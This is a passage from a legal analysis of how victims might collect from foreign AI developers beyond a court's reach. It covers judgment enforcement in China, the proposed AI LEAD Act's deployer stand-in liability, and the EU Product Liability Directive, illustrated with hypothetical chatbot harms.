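A judgment establishes that the defendant owes money, but the winner still has to find assets to collect. In federal court, the winner normally uses the collection procedures of the state where the court sits. The winner can question the defendant about its assets, seize its goods and take money from its bank accounts. The winner can also use garnishment, in which a court orders someone who owes the defendant money to pay the winner instead.

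Garnishment is probably the most useful of these against a software company, which may have no warehouse or cargo but does have customers. Suppose the Ohio hospital wins its $4 million judgment against the chatbot's developer, and an American app store owes the developer $600,000 in subscription payments each month. The hospital could ask a court to make the store hand over that money. It would recover the full judgment in seven months if the developer kept selling through the store, but the developer could stop or move its sales elsewhere.

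The developer could also have another company in its group receive the payments. A creditor can take a debtor's shares in a subsidiary, but usually not the subsidiary's own money. To reach that money, the creditor must prove that the two companies are really one business or that one used the other to avoid its debts. The drywall plaintiffs spent years on such questions.

In *Motorola v. Standard Chartered* (2014), New York's highest court held that a creditor who serves a freezing order on a bank's New York branch does not freeze accounts at its branches abroad. A Chinese bank's Manhattan office is therefore little help in reaching a developer's account in Hangzhou. Courts can sometimes freeze assets before judgment, which would stop a defendant from moving them the way CNBM Group told its subsidiaries to, but the plaintiff usually has to show a strong case and a real risk that the money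 will disappear.

### Taking an American judgment to China

Without a treaty, Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment if the other country's courts would do the same for a Chinese one, a principle known as reciprocity. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a $6.5 million judgment from Hubei province against Robinson Helicopter, an American manufacturer. In June 2017 a court in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, relied on that case to recognise a Los Angeles judgment in a share-purchase dispute. This was the first widely reported recognition of an American commercial judgment in China. A Shanghai court recognised a federal judgment from Illinois in 2018.

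Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, in force since January 2022, made reciprocity easier to show. A creditor no longer has to find an earlier case in which the foreign country enforced a Chinese judgment, because it can be enough that the country's law would allow enforcement. American courts mostly allow it, but in 2021 a New York judge refused to recognise a Beijing judgment because of doubts about the independence of Chinese courts. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

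CNBM Group's board could therefore rely less today on the assurance it heard in 2014. But the successful cases were ordinary business disputes, so they are weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat a billion-dollar claim against a state-owned manufacturer or a leading AI company. Chinese courts can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Since January 2024, the Civil Procedure Law has also let them refuse if the dispute had no proper connection with the foreign court. They can also refuse if the plaintiff did not serve the defendant properly, so a plaintiff who emails the papers to save a year may be unable to enforce the judgment in China.

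The 2022 guidance also lets courts reject the part of an award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. This mainly affects punitive damages, which American courts award to punish defendants. The Ohio hospital's $4 million in repair costs should be safe, but the studios suing MiniMax would have more trouble, because copyright law lets them claim a set sum per work without proving that they lost that much.

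### The Hague Judgments Convention

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to recognise many of one another's civil judgments without reopening the merits. It took effect in September 2023 for Ukraine and the European Union except Denmark, in October 2024 for Uruguay and in July 2025 for the United Kingdom. As of July 2025, the United States had signed but not ratified the convention and China had not signed it, so it did not apply to judgments between the two countries.

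Even if both countries joined, the convention would do little for most victims of an absent developer. It excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property claims, so it would not cover the studios' case. Its main tort provision covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm happened in the country whose court gave the judgment. The hospital's deleted records are probably not tangible property. If a medical chatbot recommended a fatal dose to a patient in Ohio, the developer would argue that it made its mistake in Hangzhou, where it trained the model. Member countries may also refuse to enforce punitive damages.

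Collecting from an American developer is easier. Most American states will enforce a foreign judgment for compensation without a treaty if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. A German who wins damages against a Californian developer can take the judgment to California, where the developer's money is, and has a better chance of collecting than an Ohioan with a judgment against a developer in Hangzhou.

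### What a court could take from MiniMax or Alibaba

If the studios won a judgment against Nanonoble, the MiniMax affiliate that collects Hailuo's subscription payments, they could try to garnish whatever Stripe and the app stores owed it, as long as the debtor was an American company. A judgment against the Shanghai company alone would not entitle the studios to Nanonoble's receipts.

They could also go to Singapore or Hong Kong. Courts in both places follow the English tradition and enforce foreign money judgments without a treaty, but they apply their own test of whether the foreign court had jurisdiction. The defendant must generally have been present in the foreign country when the plaintiff sued, or have submitted to its courts. The trademark application that helped establish jurisdiction in Los Angeles would not be enough. Nanonoble probably submitted, because it disputed the copyright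 claims themselves and brought a counterclaim. The Shanghai company objected to jurisdiction, which by itself usually does not count as submission.

This gives a developer a reason to stay away, because a defendant that was never present and never took part has a strong defense when the plaintiff tries to enforce a default judgment in Singapore or Hong Kong.

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is more exposed. It has sold cloud computing from data centers in Virginia and California, and its shares have traded in New York since 2014. The listing obliges Alibaba to disclose serious lawsuits to investors and gives them grounds to sue if it misleads them. In 2024 Alibaba agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle an American shareholder lawsuit. The listing itself gives creditors nothing to seize, because the traded shares belong to investors. But a company that depends on foreign investors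 would find it awkward to leave a large American judgment unpaid, even if most of its assets were in China.

### Why Taishan paid

The court's orders do not establish why Taishan came back. *Sanctions Pay Off In Case Against Chinese Drywall Maker* (Sundar, 2015) credited the sanctions, and the timing fits, since Taishan had ignored the $2.6 million judgment for months after its appeals failed and then paid within months of the ban. Its own drywall sales are very unlikely to have been the reason, because they had earned so little. But the ban extended to affiliates, and the court's 2017 order in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* describes a sister company that supplied building materials across North America and had an American office and sales staff. The plaintiffs' lawyers also said that the group was buying American timber.

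Taishan also had reason to return because Fallon was about to set damages for the whole class. Paying $3.2 million improved its chances of being allowed to contest a claim nearly four hundred times as large. The $248 million came only after four more years of litigation, during which Fallon extended jurisdiction to Taishan's listed parent companies. By then, the plaintiffs could have sought to enforce a final judgment against the group in any country where those companies had money.

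A developer with no American revenue would face little of this pressure. It would lose no revenue from a ban on American business, and no American customer would owe it money that a court could redirect. If it had no affiliates trading in the United States, the plaintiffs would have nobody else to pressure. It might still pay if it hoped to enter the American market later, because judgments there commonly last ten years or more, earn interest and can often be renewed. It might also pay before listing its shares, to reassure foreign investors. A developer with neither plan could leave the hospital's $4 million judgment unpaid, and the hospital would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce it.

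## Making the deployer answer for an absent developer: the AI LEAD Act

The homeowners in the drywall litigation also sued American builders and suppliers, who were much easier to reach than Taishan. A legislature can go further and make a firm within reach liable for one that is not, a rule called stand-in liability here. Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would apply this rule to AI, so that if a developer was absent or insolvent, its victims could recover from the deployer, the person or firm that had used its model.

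### What a victim would have to prove

The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Section 101 would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about the product. It would also make the developer strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even to victims who never dealt with the developer.

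A victim who alleges a defective design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But a court could infer a defect without proof of the specific defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and this one was not due solely to other causes. That would help a victim who cannot get training records from a developer in Hangzhou. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, doubts that courts can easily say what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, because its behavior depends on the training data, the safeguards and the user's prompt.

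Harm under the bill includes financial and reputational injury, so the Ohio hospital that lost its medication records would not have to overcome negligence law's reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. But it might not be entitled to sue. Section 301 gives that right to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and a developer would argue that a hospital is not an individual. The bill elsewhere refers to harm to businesses and counts companies as persons, so the drafters may not have meant to exclude companies.

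### When the deployer pays

A deployer that uses a model as its developer intended normally owes the victim nothing. Section 102 makes a deployer liable as a developer only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the model and this caused the harm. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. A company that licenses a model is not liable merely for owning or using it.

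Section 302 removes that protection when the developer is missing from the lawsuit because the court lacks jurisdiction over it, it is insolvent, or the victim has no other way to hold it responsible. The deployer may then owe whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer cannot defend itself by proving that it chose the model sensibly and used it carefully, because the case is about the developer's conduct and product.

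If the deployer asks, the court must dismiss it from the case once the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment, provided the deployer has not modified or misused the AI system. A deployer that has paid for the developer's fault can recover the money and its legal costs from the developer. If both were at fault, it can recover only the developer's share.

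### A $5 million claim

Suppose a small telehealth company in Columbus uses a chatbot licensed from a developer in Hangzhou to answer patients' questions about medicines. The company has $800,000 in assets and no insurance for AI errors. The chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together. She takes them, her kidneys fail, and she sues for $5 million.

Even if she sues only the telehealth company, she has to prove under section 101 that the developer would have been liable. She and the company would argue over the design of a model whose internals neither has seen. The company could raise the developer's defenses but would have none of the developer's test results to support them.

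The company is not liable under section 102 if the developer sold the chatbot for medical use. If the developer's terms had ruled out medical advice, giving it anyway could count as intentional misuse, which would make the company liable even if the developer were in California. Developers therefore have a reason to forbid risky uses in their terms, whether or not they expect customers to comply.

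If the developer were a solvent Californian firm that the patient had also sued, the court would have to dismiss the telehealth company, which would lose only its legal fees. If the Hangzhou developer were bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the company could owe the full $5 million. It could pay at most $800,000 and would probably close, leaving the patient at least $4.2 million short. Its right to indemnity would be worth little more than the patient's own claim against the developer, because the company would have to pursue the same firm abroad.

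The bill is least clear about a developer that is rich, within the court's jurisdiction and unwilling to pay, as Taishan was for years. This may well be the most common case. Because the bill creates a federal claim, plaintiffs could use Rule 4(k)(2) to base jurisdiction on a foreign developer's dealings with the whole country. Most developers that sell to Americans would then be within jurisdiction, and the telehealth company could bring its developer into the lawsuit and ask to be dismissed from the case.

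The company would argue that a developer worth billions is not "unable to satisfy" a $5 million judgment. The patient would reply that a developer with no assets in reach cannot satisfy any judgment in practice. The sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, supports the company's reading because it requires only that the developer be solvent. If the judge agreed with the company, the patient would have to collect in Hangzhou. The bill has no procedure for bringing the company back if the developer then refused to pay. It pauses the four-year time limit while the first case runs, so she could still try a new lawsuit.

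### Naming an agent without accepting jurisdiction

Title IV of the bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers before making an AI system available there. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents. A developer that named no agent could not deploy its systems in the country, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction to stop it. Foreign carmakers have faced a similar requirement since 1966.

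A registered agent would solve the problem of service. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention does not apply when a plaintiff can complete service inside the United States. With such an agent, the studios suing MiniMax could have delivered their papers in days. However, the agent would not have to pay if the developer lost. It would also need no assets, because the bill requires only that it be a permanent resident of the United States.

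Title IV does not provide that naming an agent amounts to consent to jurisdiction. *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) shows how much such a provision could have added. Robert Mallory, a former railroad mechanic, sued Norfolk Southern in Pennsylvania over a cancer he blamed on his work in Ohio and Virginia. The railroad was based in Virginia, but it had registered to do business in Pennsylvania, where the law expressly gives state courts general jurisdiction over companies that register. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that this basis for jurisdiction did not violate due process.

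Pennsylvania's registration law is unusually explicit about jurisdiction. Since the Supreme Court narrowed general jurisdiction in 2014, most courts, including New York's highest court in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021), have refused to infer consent to jurisdiction from registration laws that don't mention it. A court would probably not infer consent from Title IV either.

The omission may not matter much for a developer with many American customers. Naming an agent to enter the American market is itself evidence of dealing with the United States, much like the trademark application in the MiniMax case. Consent would matter more for a developer with limited American dealings, or for a claim under state law, where only the developer's contacts with one state count.

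It could also help victims collect in Singapore and Hong Kong, where an express agreement to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction usually counts as submission. Judges might hesitate over an agreement that a statute had forced on the developer, but the victim would have a better argument than she has now. Deployers would also benefit, because a developer that had consented could no longer contest jurisdiction and leave them liable in its place.

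The injunction is a weak threat against a developer that ignores American courts. The bill sets no fine for failing to register and does not forbid Americans from using an unregistered developer's model. It would mainly affect developers willing to follow the rules to keep American customers.

### People using AI at home

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for "personal or commercial use", and section 302 makes no exception for private users. Suppose a homeowner disputes a plumber's bill and asks a foreign developer's agent to get a refund. The agent emails the plumber's other customers with invented accusations, and the plumber loses work. Section 102 would normally protect the homeowner, who intended none of this. But if the developer was outside the court's jurisdiction, the plumber could sue her as if she had built the agent. If the agent had come from a solvent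 American developer that was a party to the case, the court would have to dismiss her from the case.

Very few people would expect their choice of app to have that effect. The risk extends beyond chatbots, because the definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover much ordinary software that makes recommendations. A judge might spare the homeowner because section 302 says a deployer "may" be liable, not that it must be. Limiting the section to commercial deployers would be safer.

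In other cases the stand-in rule would leave plaintiffs with nobody to sue. The bill's findings refer to teenagers who died after using chatbots. If a teenager in Ohio signs up directly with a foreign developer, the only deployers may be the developer and the teenager himself. His parents would have no American firm to sue unless a court decided that the app store was operating the chatbot.

### Innocent sellers and foreign manufacturers

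In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of the bill, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and pointed out that parents can sue the car's maker. If they cannot reach a foreign maker, parents in many states can sue the shop that sold the car.

That rule grew out of strict product liability, which American courts applied to shops as well as manufacturers. A hardware store could be liable for a hidden defect in a drill it sold in a sealed box. From the late 1970s, many states passed "innocent seller" statutes, which protect such a store and direct the victim to the manufacturer. Many of these statutes make the seller liable again if the manufacturer is unavailable. Ohio holds the seller liable as if it were the manufacturer when the manufacturer can't be sued in Ohio's courts, or when the victim couldn't enforce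 a judgment because the manufacturer is insolvent. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, traces part of the AI LEAD Act to a model product liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for mostly conservative state legislators.

Some states deal better with a manufacturer like Taishan. Washington's statute makes the seller liable if the victim would very probably be unable to enforce a judgment against the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer is rich. Illinois lets a victim bring a dismissed seller back into the case if the manufacturer turns out to be unreachable or unable to pay. Either provision would help the patient in Columbus.

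The AI LEAD Act also extends the idea to people whom innocent seller statutes do not cover. Shops were strictly liable before their states passed these statutes, so the exception only restored the old rule, and the shops had made money from selling the product. A deployer may be just a customer. If a carpenter's imported saw throws its blade at a passerby, the carpenter is liable for using it carelessly but not for the manufacturer's design.

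A closer precedent for the requirement to name an agent is the Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, which members of Congress introduced repeatedly from 2009, partly in response to the Chinese drywall. It would have required foreign makers of drugs, chemicals, consumer goods and some other products to name an agent in a state with a substantial connection to their American business. By naming an agent, they would have consented to the jurisdiction of the courts there. Products from a manufacturer without an agent could not have entered the country.

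Congress never passed it. Title IV of the AI LEAD Act keeps the agent requirement but omits the consent requirement and the import ban. An import ban would be harder to apply to AI anyway, because customs officers can hold physical goods such as drywall but can't intercept a model's responses from a server abroad.

### Blackburn's draft and a model state bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee copied the AI LEAD Act's liability rules into a much larger draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft repeats, in nearly the same words, the rule making a deployer answer for an absent developer, the conditions for dismissing a deployer and the provision on a foreign developer's agent. It still counts private users as deployers and still does not treat naming an agent as consent.

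The main difference for victims is how the draft treats state law. Both texts override state law only where it conflicts with them, but the AI LEAD Act also says that states may give people stronger protection, a clause Blackburn's liability title omits. If Ohio made every commercial deployer strictly liable, a deployer could more easily argue under Blackburn's draft that the law conflicted with the deployer's own federal protection. The argument might still fail. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points to other provisions in the draft that preserve state law (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

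The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a model bill for state legislatures. The act has no stand-in rule and covers only the most capable AI models. It makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally means that the victim can collect the whole award from any of them. But each is liable only to the extent that its own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause connected closely enough to the harm for the law to impose liability.

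In the Columbus case, the patient might argue that the telehealth company should have had a pharmacist check the chatbot's advice. If that failure helped cause her injury, she could seek the full $5 million from the company, which could then try to recover the developer's share from it. If the company had done nothing wrong, she could not collect from it. This approach is fairer to careful deployers than the AI LEAD Act, but it leaves some victims of absent developers with nothing.

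The model bill would not make an absent developer easier to sue either. It covers harm to a state's residents, but a state cannot extend its courts' jurisdiction past constitutional limits by defining its law broadly. The bill also does not require developers to name an agent. It does deal well with terms like Hailuo's, which require users to cover claims against Nanonoble. It voids any contract that makes others in the supply chain indemnify a developer for liability under the bill. The AI LEAD Act instead forbids terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, so a court would have to decide whether such an indemnity meets that description.

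### Whether a small firm can carry the risk

Small deployers can object that they know little about a model's safety and could not pay for a serious accident. Shavell's work on judgment-proof parties supports the second point. Suppose a foreign chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million injury, and a safer American one would avoid that risk but cost $3,000 more a year. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, so the safer chatbot is worth buying. But the telehealth company has only $800,000 to lose, so its expected liability is $800 a year. It would keep the cheaper chatbot, whereas a company with $5 million in assets would switch.

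Supporters of the rule can reply that the company, not the patient, chose the chatbot. The company also doesn't need to understand how the model works. It can check whether the developer has an American office, enough money and insurance, and buy elsewhere if not. Those checks are much easier than judging whether the model is safe. If enough customers did this, an absent developer would have to cut its prices or establish itself in the United States, and would lose some of the advantage that critics expect liability to give it.

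The argument from choice does not work for past purchases. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. A deployer could therefore owe millions because of a supplier it chose before the rule existed.

A deployer could protect itself by arranging an indemnity in advance. Unlike the patient, the company has a contract with the developer, and the two could agree to settle disputes by arbitration in Singapore. China belongs to the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires its members to enforce most foreign arbitration awards, so an award against the developer should be easier to collect in Hangzhou than an American court's judgment. A bank guarantee would be better because the company could collect from the bank instead.

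Few small customers can negotiate terms like these, and most accept whatever the developer has posted online. The bill might even void an agreement to use only arbitration, because section 201 voids contract language that "proscribes any forum" and such an agreement closes the courts to the parties. The drafters presumably wanted to protect deployers and consumers from one-sided terms, but the section could make a deployer's indemnity harder to collect.

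The case for stand-in liability is much stronger when the deployer is large. An American cloud company that runs a foreign model for thousands of customers also counts as a deployer, because it operates the model for others to use. It could test the model, buy insurance and insist on a guarantee. If the telehealth company used the chatbot through such a cloud service, the patient could try to make the cloud company pay instead. But the bill does not rank deployers, so she could still sue only the telehealth company. A rule that placed liability first on the large business closest to the developer would give her a better chance of full payment and leave fewer small firms facing claims they cannot afford.

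### The bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act has not advanced since its introduction. AIP's bill-tracking page, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four cosponsors, including members of both parties and one independent, and no later action. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed the same status on August 3, 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any new version would need another Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring from the Senate. Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass as written. Barnes & Thornburg still described Blackburn's text as a discussion draft in March 2026.

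Interest in liability has grown since then. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. It remains unsettled whether developers or their customers should pay. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft proposal in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

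Hawley has also moved to a narrower proposal, a bill on hacking by AI agents that he introduced with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). As Hawley described the plan in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Under that standard, a user who had deployed an agent carefully would not have to pay for an absent developer's recklessness, and the victim would have to pursue the developer abroad.

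## Making importers, representatives and platforms answer: the EU Product Liability Directive

The AI LEAD Act would make the user of an absent developer's model liable. European law relies more on the firms that bring a product to market. Under a 1985 directive, a person hurt by a defective foreign product can sue its importer without proving that the importer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules. It makes more firms liable and makes clear that software is a product. The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to transpose it, meaning to pass the national laws that put it into effect.

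The new directive covers products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Its original text left products launched on December 9 under neither the old directive nor the new one, until a correction in May 2026 brought them under the new one. A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules, but Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring it under the new ones.

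### Products, victims and losses

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product. Under the new directive it is one, whether it runs on the user's laptop or the developer's server. In the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, the European Union names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. A business's free service can also count as a product.

Information does not count as a product under EU product liability law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column with mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines is also just information. A patient harmed by the answer would reply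 that the defect is in the software that produced it. The Directive's recitals support the patient, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes.

Only individuals have a right to compensation, though a group acting for victims or an insurer that has paid a victim can bring the claim. Victims can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data that they did not use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

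The directive protects someone like the patient in Columbus whose kidneys failed after a chatbot gave her bad advice. A hospital in Munich would have no claim under the directive if a chatbot deleted its records, as happened in Ohio, because the hospital is not an individual and its records are professional data. A retired teacher whose bank account an AI agent had emptied would probably have no claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that companies selling agents under their own brand must pay for injuries to people but not for lost money. The hospital and the teacher would have to use ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place.

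The patient would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. This helps against a developer that keeps its test records in Hangzhou, but less against an importer, which can't disclose records it doesn't have. If technical complexity then makes proof excessively difficult, she could rely on another presumption, which only requires her to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make this presumption easier to use.

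### From the manufacturer to the marketplace

Article 8 lists the firms a victim can sue, starting with the manufacturer, which is liable wherever it is based. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product counts as a manufacturer, so a German telehealth company that sold a Hangzhou chatbot under its own brand would be liable for the chatbot's defects. A company that substantially modifies a model without the developer's involvement and then offers it to others also counts as a manufacturer, unless the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, the component's maker is liable as well, so an app company and the developer of the model inside its app could both owe the victim compensation.

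If the manufacturer or component maker is based outside the EU, the importer is liable too. The importer is whoever places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market. The victim can claim the whole sum from the importer without first showing that the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's jurisdiction, as she would have to before suing a careful deployer under the AI LEAD Act. The importer can then try to recover the money from the developer under national law.

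The directive also makes the foreign manufacturer's authorised representative liable for the harm, on the same condition. An authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. Manufacturers usually appoint one because a product safety law requires it. The representative normally keeps documents and answers regulators.

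If there is no importer in the EU and no authorised representative, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, which is a business that provides at least two of four services (storing, packing, addressing and dispatching) for goods it doesn't own. A typical example is a warehouse that ships parcels for foreign online sellers.

A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available. If the victim cannot identify any of these firms in the EU, they can ask the distributor, which becomes liable only if it fails to name such a firm, or the distributor that supplied it, within one month. Naming a developer in Hangzhou shouldn't be enough, because the developer is neither in the EU nor a distributor. A shop that bought software directly from that developer and resold it in Germany would probably be the importer anyway.

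The one-month rule also applies to online platforms where consumers buy from traders, but only if the platform presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think it came from the platform itself or from a trader under its control. A marketplace that clearly identifies the foreign seller can therefore avoid liability. In cases about Amazon, American courts have disagreed on whether such a marketplace is liable.

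Gibson Dunn says the list is meant to give injured people a party they can reach within the EU. That is realistic for a kettle, because somebody has to bring it through customs and somebody usually has to store it, but software doesn't need anyone to do either.

### The exemption for free and open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. Posting it in an open repository does not by itself put it on the market. Supplying it becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it, or if the supplier collects users' personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

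A university laboratory that posts a small model for other researchers should be exempt. The exemption is less clear for a company like Alibaba, which gives away some of its models and sells cloud computing. Alibaba could argue that anyone may download the model without paying or providing data. A victim could reply that the free model attracts paying customers and that the directive covers products a business supplies free of charge. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds software, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that a free tool on a company's website would probably fall outside the exemption because the business context matters more than the price. This seems right for a tool that advertises the company's paid services, but Januschewsky is not certain, and the directive's wording leaves room for doubt.

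When the exemption applies, it protects the model's author but not a company that builds the model into a commercial product. That company is liable as a manufacturer, including for defects in the free model.

### A chatbot on a foreign server

Suppose a patient in Munich subscribes to a medical chatbot through its developer's website. The developer and its servers are in Hangzhou, and the developer has no company in Europe. The chatbot gives her the same bad advice that the patient in Columbus received, and she suffers the same injury.

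The developer is liable as the manufacturer, but the claimant would struggle to find anyone else to sue. No warehouse, shop or marketplace was involved, and on the simplest reading of the directive there was no importer either, because she dealt directly with the developer.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the EU's general product safety law both define an importer as a person or firm in the EU. The Product Liability Directive leaves out that requirement, so a developer that sells directly to Europeans could also be read as its own importer. This would not help the patient, who would still be suing the same company in Hangzhou. Her lawyers would have only a weak argument that the importer was a European cloud company whose servers carried the chatbot's traffic, because that company supplies computing to the developer and doesn't supply the chatbot to patients.

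The patient would be better off if the developer had a European subsidiary that provided the service. OpenAI's terms, for example, name an Irish company as the provider of ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area. That company looks much more like an importer, since it supplies American software to people in the EU. The directive therefore works better against foreign developers that set up in Europe than against those that sell only from their own foreign websites, because the latter have no European subsidiary to sue.

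If the patient had downloaded the chatbot from an app store, she could try to sue the store's European company as an importer or distributor. The store would reply that it was only an intermediary and had named the developer on the download page. If a court accepted that, the store would not be liable.

### The AI Act's authorised representative

The Product Liability Directive does not require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, but other EU laws may. Since August 2025, Article 54 of the AI Act has required developers outside the EU to appoint one before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Developers that release their models under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the model is capable enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk.

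The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must give up the role if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Article 54 does not require it to pay victims or accept lawsuits on the developer's behalf.

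The Product Liability Directive may still make a representative appointed under the AI Act pay compensation. The directive's definition of an authorised representative requires only a written mandate from the manufacturer for specified tasks, which an AI Act representative has. The representative could object that its mandate covers paperwork for a model, while the product that injured the patient was a chatbot. The patient could answer that the model is a component of the chatbot, and that the directive also covers the representatives of component makers. The wording favors her, particularly if the same developer made both the model and the chatbot.

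In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court held that a representative appointed under the EU's data protection law was not liable for the foreign company's own breaches, because the law did not clearly make it liable. The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, names authorised representatives among the firms that must compensate victims.

Even if the patient is right, the representative may be a small firm that could pay only a fraction of her award. The directive does not require representatives or importers to carry insurance. EU rules for medical devices are stricter. They require manufacturers to have financial cover in proportion to the risk, and they make the authorised representative liable when a foreign manufacturer has broken its obligations. A chatbot sold to advise patients on treatment may well be a medical device, but a general chatbot that someone asks about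 drugs probably isn't.

Some developers will have no representative. Article 54 generally does not apply to a company that builds its chatbot on another company's model, and a developer it does cover might not comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model from the EU market. A developer with no European assets could ignore a fine as easily as a judgment, so the Commission would need help from companies that control access to European users.

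### Suing the developer in Europe

The EU's Brussels I regulation determines which member state's courts can hear a case. A victim can sue an EU-based company in the company's home country or, in a tort case, in the place where the harm occurred. An importer in Dublin could have to defend itself in Munich if the harm occurred there.

When the defendant is outside the EU, the Brussels I regulation mostly leaves jurisdiction to national law. German courts can hear a tort claim if the injury happened in Germany. In France, Article 14 of the Civil Code lets French citizens sue foreign defendants at home solely because they are French, and Brussels I extends this right to anyone domiciled in France. A French court may therefore have jurisdiction where an American court would find that the defendant had too few contacts with the forum.

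A common rule also lets consumers sue in their home country if a business directed its activities there and the dispute concerns their contract with it, even if the business is outside the EU. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a website does not target a country merely because people there can open it. Using the country's language or currency, or paying search engines to bring in customers from there, matters more. In 2020 the Court extended the consumer rule to tort claims that are inseparable from the contract. The Munich patient could probably rely on this because she had a subscription. A person harmed by someone else's use of the chatbot could not, and would need a national rule.

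Once she had a German judgment, the patient could enforce it in any other member state without first asking a court there to recognise it. If the developer had money in Dublin or Luxembourg, she could try to seize it. She might still have to collect in China. France, Italy, Spain and several other member states have treaties with China that cover civil judgments, which gives their plaintiffs an advantage over Americans. Germany has no such treaty, so she would have to rely on reciprocity, like the Ohio hospital. Even with the treaty, a French plaintiff could have trouble in China if the French court had taken the case only because of the plaintiff's nationality.

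### Compensation schemes

If victims cannot obtain compensation under the directive, member states may pay them from a compensation scheme. The directive recommends schemes that do not use public money, but it does not require a state to have one. Some member states already compensate people harmed by medicines, even when the medicine was not defective.

The provision applies when nobody can be held liable, or when the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist. The Munich patient may not qualify, because the developer is liable, solvent and still in business but refuses to pay. The AI LEAD Act has much the same difficulty with a developer like Taishan. A member state could probably still help the patient, since the recitals place national health systems, social security and insurance schemes outside the directive's scope. It could fund a scheme with a levy on AI companies that sell there,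 but the companies it could collect from would then be paying the compensation this developer owes.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

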